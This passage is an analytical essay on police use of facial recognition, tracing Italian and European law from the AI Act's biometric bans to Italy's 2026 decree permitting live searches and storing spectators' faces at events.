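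Like SARI Enterprise, such an app searches for one face at a time, but while the person is standing in front of an officer. There may be no crime under investigation and no time for a trained examiner to compare the pictures. With 200 million images to search, the app could well return a lookalike, and an officer who trusts the match could detain someone because of another person's deportation order.

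These reports reminded Frediani of an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security site, written by former soldiers for a military readership. She summarised its question as whether the methods and technologies of war would spread into "so-called liberal-democratic" societies. The passages she quoted are only about how democracies fight. They discuss whether Western states will copy Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and the danger of a kind of war that puts computational efficiency ahead of human judgment. Frediani extended the question to policing at home through her heading, which moves from distant battlefields to the street outside, and through the examples she gave before citing the article.

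Her best example is Zignal Labs, a platform that analyses more than 8 billion social media posts a day. She cited a report by The Lever, an American investigative outlet, that ICE had signed a $5.7 million contract for it and that the Israeli army and the Pentagon also used it. This shows that ICE and armed forces use the same product, but not that ICE took the idea from an army. Another example, an iris scanner that ICE had bought for use in the street, was originally designed to identify people in custody, not for combat. Clearview's early users included banks and shops, and her account doesn't connect Mobile Fortify with the military.

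The examples are better evidence that identity checks are moving from places where people expect them, such as borders and detention centres, into ordinary streets. To show that the methods came from war, Frediani would have needed a case in which the police adopted a tool from soldiers who had used it first.

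## The campaign for a ban and the laws on public surveillance

On 1 March 2020, Frediani reported that a French court had ruled against a regional government's plan to scan faces at two schools. She called the French regulator's reasoning "simple but crucial". She wrote that a badge could evidently control entry less invasively, so this particular use violated the GDPR.

Her argument holds even if the software never makes a mistake. A scanner that recognised every pupil perfectly would still collect face templates from children for a job that a badge can do. By contrast, objections about accuracy, such as those that followed the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, weaken as the software improves.

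Frediani's conclusion also falls well short of a call for a total ban, because it concerned one use of the technology. She described the ruling as a victory for "the front hostile to widespread facial recognition", without counting herself as part of that front. Someone who accepts her conclusion can still support a live search for a kidnapped child, where a badge can't replace facial recognition. In the same issue she described the trial at Fiumicino airport without asking whether a boarding pass would work just as well.

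The strength of the argument depends on how well badges work as an alternative. Pupils can lend them to friends and intruders can steal them, so the region could have replied that face scans keep strangers out more reliably. It would then have had to show that badges failed badly enough to justify scanning every child every morning.

### Exams at home

In June 2020 Frediani covered the software that Italian universities were using to monitor students who sat exams at home. The pandemic had closed exam halls, which made a substitute for the software harder to find. In September 2021 the Garante fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over one such program, Respondus, which recorded students through their webcams and flagged behaviour that might indicate cheating.

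The Garante found that the program processed biometric data and that the university had no valid legal basis for this. Bocconi could not rely on its students' consent, because they were hardly free to refuse the institution that was examining them. The French court had taken a similar view of the pupils' consent. An institution can therefore lose such a case even when it has no obvious alternative to the technology, such as a badge.

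### Reclaim Your Face

EDRi and other European rights groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in October 2020. Its Italian members included the Hermes Center and Privacy Network. The campaigners asked for much more than Frediani had. They wanted the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance, their term for processing the biometric data of many people in public without individual suspicion. The ban would not have covered all facial recognition. People could still legally unlock their phones with their faces, for example.

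In February 2021 the campaign opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that obliges the European Commission to respond if a million people sign it, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. Fewer than 100,000 people had signed when it closed in 2022. The idea had more support among politicians. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament called for a total ban on biometric identification in public spaces, according to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026). Several member states wanted more freedom for their police, and the final law was a compromise.

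Amnesty International, one of Frediani's employers, started its own campaign, Ban the Scan, in January 2021. According to Antigone, an Italian association concerned with prisons and criminal justice, the campaign sought to prohibit facial recognition for mass surveillance. The fact that Frediani worked for Amnesty doesn't mean she shared this position. Her argument about the schools is compatible with a ban but doesn't require one.

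### What the AI Act bans and permits

The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Four of its rules matter most here:

- **Live identification.** Police may not use it in public places, with three exceptions. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety; and locate or identify suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours.
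- **After-the-fact identification.** The Act treats this as high-risk but legal. To search for a particular suspect, police need approval within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need it to put a first name to a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts linked to the offence.
- **Collecting faces.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras.
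- **Predicting crime.** Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence solely from a profile or from personality traits. Police may still use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about criminal activity.

The exceptions still allow many police uses. A typical SARI Enterprise search, which starts with a picture of an unknown robber, looks like the "first name" case and so would probably need no outside approval. The ban on crime prediction covers only judgments about individuals, so it doesn't apply to software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries. Scuola Interforze's *Quaderno 1 2026* (2026), a textbook from the Interior Ministry's police school, has sections on predictive policing and on assessing how dangerous a person is to society.

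The rules on after-the-fact searches have also been delayed, because they belong to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 (Padella, 2026, *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*). Antigone also objects to exemptions that spare police systems the conformity assessments required in other sectors.

### The case for police use

In 2023, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi proposed facial recognition cameras for stations, hospitals and shopping areas. Three years later, his government drafted a decree on police use of AI. In an Il Sole 24 Ore article that Padella cites, he defended the decree as a way to put AI at the service of the police without creating a "Big Brother".

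The case for live facial recognition is strongest when police are looking for victims of kidnapping and trafficking. Officers at a large station cannot compare every passer-by with a photograph, and searching the footage afterwards may come hours too late. Pasquale Stanzione, the chairman of the Garante, agreed that the technology has "significant investigative value" if the police use it in a limited way and with safeguards.

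Critics reply that a live system must scan everyone to find one person, and that a government can add new purposes once the cameras are in place. The emergency cases also don't justify the decree's most disputed provision, which would have the police collect the faces of people nobody was looking for.

### From the moratorium to draft decree 418

In December 2021 Parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places by public bodies and private companies until the end of 2023, and it later extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. The police could still use the technology with the approval of the Garante, which had declined to approve SARI Real Time earlier that year. Letting the moratorium lapse would not have been enough to permit live identification, because a country that wants to use the exceptions to the AI Act's ban on it must write them into national law.

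A law of September 2025 instructed the government to do so by decree. The draft, number 418, reached Parliament on 24 June 2026, three weeks after Frediani's death, so she did not comment on it. The government's explanatory report, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), describes three procedures, two in Articles 8 and 10 of the decree and the third in a new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure.

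| | Article 8 | Article 359-ter | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of search | Live | Live | After the fact |
| Purpose | Prevent a serious threat; find missing people and victims | Find suspects, fugitives and victims during an investigation | Identify suspects after an offence |
| Who approves it | Chief prosecutor | Judge | A designated police officer is responsible |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable | Stored faces kept for 7 days |

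Article 8 limits the police to confirming the identity of particular people or looking for them. The watch list may come from existing police databases or pictures the police obtained lawfully. The draft expressly bans databases made by untargeted scraping, which would rule out Clearview's.

Article 9 adds controls on both kinds of live search. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, keep unalterable logs for five years and notify the Garante after each use. A prosecutor or judge can delay the notification by three months, and then by three more. The Garante had wanted a law that dealt with false matches, but this one mostly defers the matter, leaving minimum accuracy standards and the way to monitor bias to a later ministerial decree.

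Critics objected to having a prosecutor grant authorisation under Article 8, because prosecutors also bring the charges. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) notes that in other areas of Italian criminal procedure an impartial judge grants this kind of authorisation. In its own report, the government calls a judge's approval the "essential" safeguard for Article 359-ter, given how intrusive live identification is, yet the technology is just as intrusive under Article 8.

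The government can point out that Article 8 applies before a crime is committed, and that Italian prosecutors already authorise preventive wiretaps. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the case to trial is not independent enough to authorise access to the data. A defence lawyer could try the same argument against Article 8, although it would be harder to make when no investigation has begun.

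### Faces stored at public events

Article 10 would let the police add facial recognition software to security cameras that are already legal, but they could switch on the recognition only after an offence or attempted offence. They would also need footage and other verifiable evidence pointing to a suspect. They could not base a decision with harmful legal consequences for someone on the software's result alone.

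The problem is paragraph 3 of the article, which would allow the system to process the biometric data of everyone who enters places and events with particular public order needs. The system could store the data locally with each person's name and any seat number. After a crime, the police would compare the suspect's face with the stored data. Otherwise, the system would delete the data after seven days. Stadium managers and event organisers could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge.

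Suppose 60,000 people attend a match and the false match rate is one in a million. Searching the spectators' stored faces would produce 0.06 false matches on average, or one in about seventeen searches. Searching ten million faces in AFIS at the same rate would produce ten false matches per search. The database of spectators is also much more likely to include the culprit, and it already contains everyone's name. Judged only on accuracy, Article 10 would therefore be less objectionable than the system the Italian police use every day.

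Article 10 is weaker on necessity. The police would take the biometric data of 60,000 people, nearly all of whom will do nothing wrong, to make a possible search easier. In a stadium with named tickets and numbered seats, ordinary footage and the seating plan may already identify someone who throws a flare. This method works less well once people have changed seats, and it doesn't work in a square, so the government could argue that it needs biometric data in some places. But the draft did not limit the storage of this data to places where other methods had failed.

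According to Magenta, the government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate stages, with biometric processing only after an offence. This is hard to reconcile with the explanatory report, which describes "automated processing" of people's biometric data as they enter. If the software computes a template of a person's face at the gate, biometric processing has begun, even if no one ever searches for that face.

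### The July hearings and the warning from Brussels

Parliament's committees heard objections to both the draft's general design and its details. The lawyer Micozzi (2026) argued in *Relazione per l'audizione* that the draft did not fully meet the criteria in the law that authorised it. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), another paper for the hearings, put Article 10 first among its eight points. It also raised the emergency procedure in Article 8, which lets the police start a live search after notifying the prosecutor orally.

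The Garante gave a favourable opinion on 14 July, but with conditions. It wanted the text to state explicitly that the police could analyse the stored data only after a crime, and it thought the definition of the places where they could collect faces was too broad.

At the end of July a European Commission spokesperson said that the AI Act prohibited live identification in public spaces, with "strictly limited exceptions". The Italian press treated this as a warning to the Italian government, and opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, said the decree risked allowing the mass collection of biometric data, and announced an urgent question to the Commission.

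In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson restated the law but did not declare the Italian draft illegal. The remarks also concerned live identification, while the dispute was mainly about storing faces for later. Critics might have a better argument under the AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping from security cameras. It is debatable whether recording everyone at a gate counts as "scraping", but this would create a facial recognition database full of people the police had no reason to target.

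### What the government changed

The Council of Ministers approved the decree on 4 August 2026, after a week of friction between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that the decree kept the same framework for facial recognition and added more safeguards.

The June draft already required deletion after seven days, and it already sent some live searches to a prosecutor and others to a judge. Yet il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) listed the seven-day limit and checks by both prosecutor and judge among the new guarantees. According to Il Post, Deputy Justice Minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said that prosecutors and judges would share the checks in a "diversified" way but did not specify how. The procedure for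 starting a live search under Article 8 apparently did not change.

The rule on watch lists became stricter. The June draft required a database "adequate" for the purpose, while the August text required one made specifically for each purpose and required the police to delete it when the authorisation expires. This should make it harder to keep a general list and use it whenever the cameras are on.

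If a live search is unauthorised, the police must stop the system and delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* pointed out that the August text did not explain which legal bases would count. The Garante had asked the government to define the exception by law, warning that it could substantially weaken existing protections. The government instead added a general reference to the 2018 decree on police data. An officer who switched on the cameras without permission might therefore still find a reason to keep the recordings.

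The decree was published in the Official Gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It still allows the police to store faces at certain places and events. According to the summary of the published rules in Studio Cataldi's *IA*, the police may link images of people's faces to the identity details on their tickets, use facial recognition after an offence, and keep the data for seven days.

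That summary refers to images, whereas the June draft referred to biometric data. The difference could matter because, if the system stores only photographs and computes templates after a crime, most people at a match will never have their faces turned into biometric data. The police will still have a named photograph of each of them for a week that the software can search.
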